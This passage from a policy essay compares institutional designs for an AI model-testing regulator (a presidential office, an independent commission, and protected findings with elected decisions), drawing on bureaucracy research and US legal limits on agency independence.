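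Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to knowledge that loses some of its value when an official leaves. Skill at testing frontier models is worth a great deal to AI companies, so people will acquire much of it even without being offered influence over policy. An AI testing body could therefore have experts who are not zealots, but their reward for becoming experts would be the prospect of an industry job. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) likewise found that keeping committed experts in an agency requires very different pay and promotion rules when their expertise has value in the private sector. They also assume that politicians can't make a binding promise not to meddle, which makes influence over policy a weaker reward.

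Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that agencies should employ people whose preferences differ from the public's, because people work harder for a cause they care about. The best officials favor the people they deal with at some agencies and are hostile to them at others. For example, a social worker who likes her clients and a tax inspector who distrusts taxpayers may both be good at their jobs. But the paper's 2004 draft predicts that recruits will split into two groups, the people an agency would most want and those it would least want. An AI testing body could attract both engineers who worry about the technology and enthusiasts who want to remove obstacles to it, and protection from dismissal would keep both groups in their jobs.

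### Three designs for an AI regulator

Governments could put an AI regulator under the president's direct control, give it to an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, or protect only its technical findings and leave policy choices to elected officials. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Design | Who can correct an error | How fast | Who can abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
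| Presidential office | The president; voters; courts, if the office issued a binding order | Days for the president, up to four years for voters, months or years for courts | The president and close aides |
| Independent commission | Courts; the legislature, by changing the law; new commissioners | Months or years; about three to four years to replace a majority | A majority of commissioners; legislators who control the budget |
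| Protected findings, elected decisions | Testers and outside reviewers, for findings; elected officials, for decisions | Weeks for findings, days for decisions | Testers who slant a finding; politicians who choose what to test or cut the budget |

If an office under the president's control blocks a harmless model by mistake, the president can reverse the decision the same day. Responsibility is also clear, because a president who can dismiss the regulator can't blame a disaster on the regulator's independence. CAISI is already close to this design because political appointees control it, though it has no power to block anything.

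The same control makes it easy to punish a company through selective testing, even if every published finding is true. Courts could strike down an unlawful order, as one did when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but they couldn't do much about a test the office never ran. Elections are a weak check on this abuse because voters choose a president for many reasons and can't judge a report they have never seen.

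To punish a company through an independent commission, a government would have to persuade several commissioners with secure jobs. If a commission has five members on seven-year terms, as the FTC does, and the terms are evenly staggered, one term ends about every 17 months. A new president would need roughly three to four years to replace three members. That delay protects companies from a vindictive president, but it also keeps a mistaken majority in office just as long. Courts can catch some errors sooner, though Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson think courts judge an agency's procedures better than its scientific analysis.

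Members with secure jobs can also abuse their power themselves. They could keep one company under investigation for years because they dislike its business, and voters would have no one to vote out. In that case the president would be right to complain that the agency was using government power without answering to the public.

*Slaughter* probably rules out this design for an American federal body that can write rules or fine companies, though states and other countries can still use it. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners in March 2025, saying their service did not fit the administration's priorities. If a president can do that, a commission offers companies little protection. Congress could respond by taking powers back from such agencies, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Gorsuch expects a president would veto the attempt.

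One option is to give testers secure jobs and leave the decisions to elected officials. The testers would run the same tests on every model above a set capability level and publish a summary by a fixed date. They would estimate the risk without recommending a response. A minister or president would then decide whether to delay the model, and would have to explain the decision in public. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes a similar rule in banking, where officials must respond publicly to a standard indicator but keep the final say.

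Suppose testers estimate a 25 percent chance that a model has a real problem. An official who thinks a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless delay has a threshold of 20 percent and delays the model. An official who thinks the two are equally bad has a threshold of 50 percent and allows it. Voters can see both the estimate and the choice, so they can blame the official for the choice without blaming them for the estimate. A government could still restrict a company it disliked, but everyone would see if it didn't restrict a rival with the same result.

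### Objections to protecting only the findings

Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. To say that a model gives "real help" with hacking, a tester must decide how much help counts and whose performance to use as the baseline, such as a novice's or that of a skilled person with a manual. A tester who wants a delay could raise her estimate from 15 to 25 percent, and the official above her could not easily tell. Job security would protect her. Outside reviewers could repeat the tests, but a company's reputation might suffer for weeks before they reported. A panel of officials could limit her discretion by settling the definitions in advance, but politicians would want to choose the panel.

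Politicians could also manipulate a body even if they can't change its findings. They could set the capability level so that it applied to one company but not another, or cut the budget until the testers could cover only a few models. A rule written into law would make this harder, but governments change such rules. American regulators tightened their framework for designating financial institutions as systemically important in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*.

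The design also loses the advantage that Tai identified. If the minister sees the evidence and makes the decision, a company only has to produce evidence good enough for her, even if the testers would have required more. This objection is weaker where the government runs its own tests, but evaluators still depend on companies for access and much of their information. A minister may also ignore the findings, in which case protected findings would help voters assign blame after a disaster but would not have prevented it.

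In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials invest in knowledge that only their agency can use only if they have both job security and influence over policy. This design gives testers job security but no influence over policy. They may feel that publishing a finding everyone reads is influence enough. If they don't, the body would depend on people who learned the work in order to sell that expertise later.

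Accountability could suffer as well. A minister who allows a dangerous model may say that she followed the science, while the testers reply that they only reported a number. Under a presidential office, voters would know that one person was responsible for both the testing and the decision. Requiring the minister to justify her decision by its costs and benefits would reduce the problem, but she could still use a vague finding to avoid blame.

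Finally, legal protection for regulators is uncertain in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. The Supreme Court did say that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature." A body that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep its independence from the president. But it would depend for its budget and instructions on congressional committees, which AI companies already know how to lobby.
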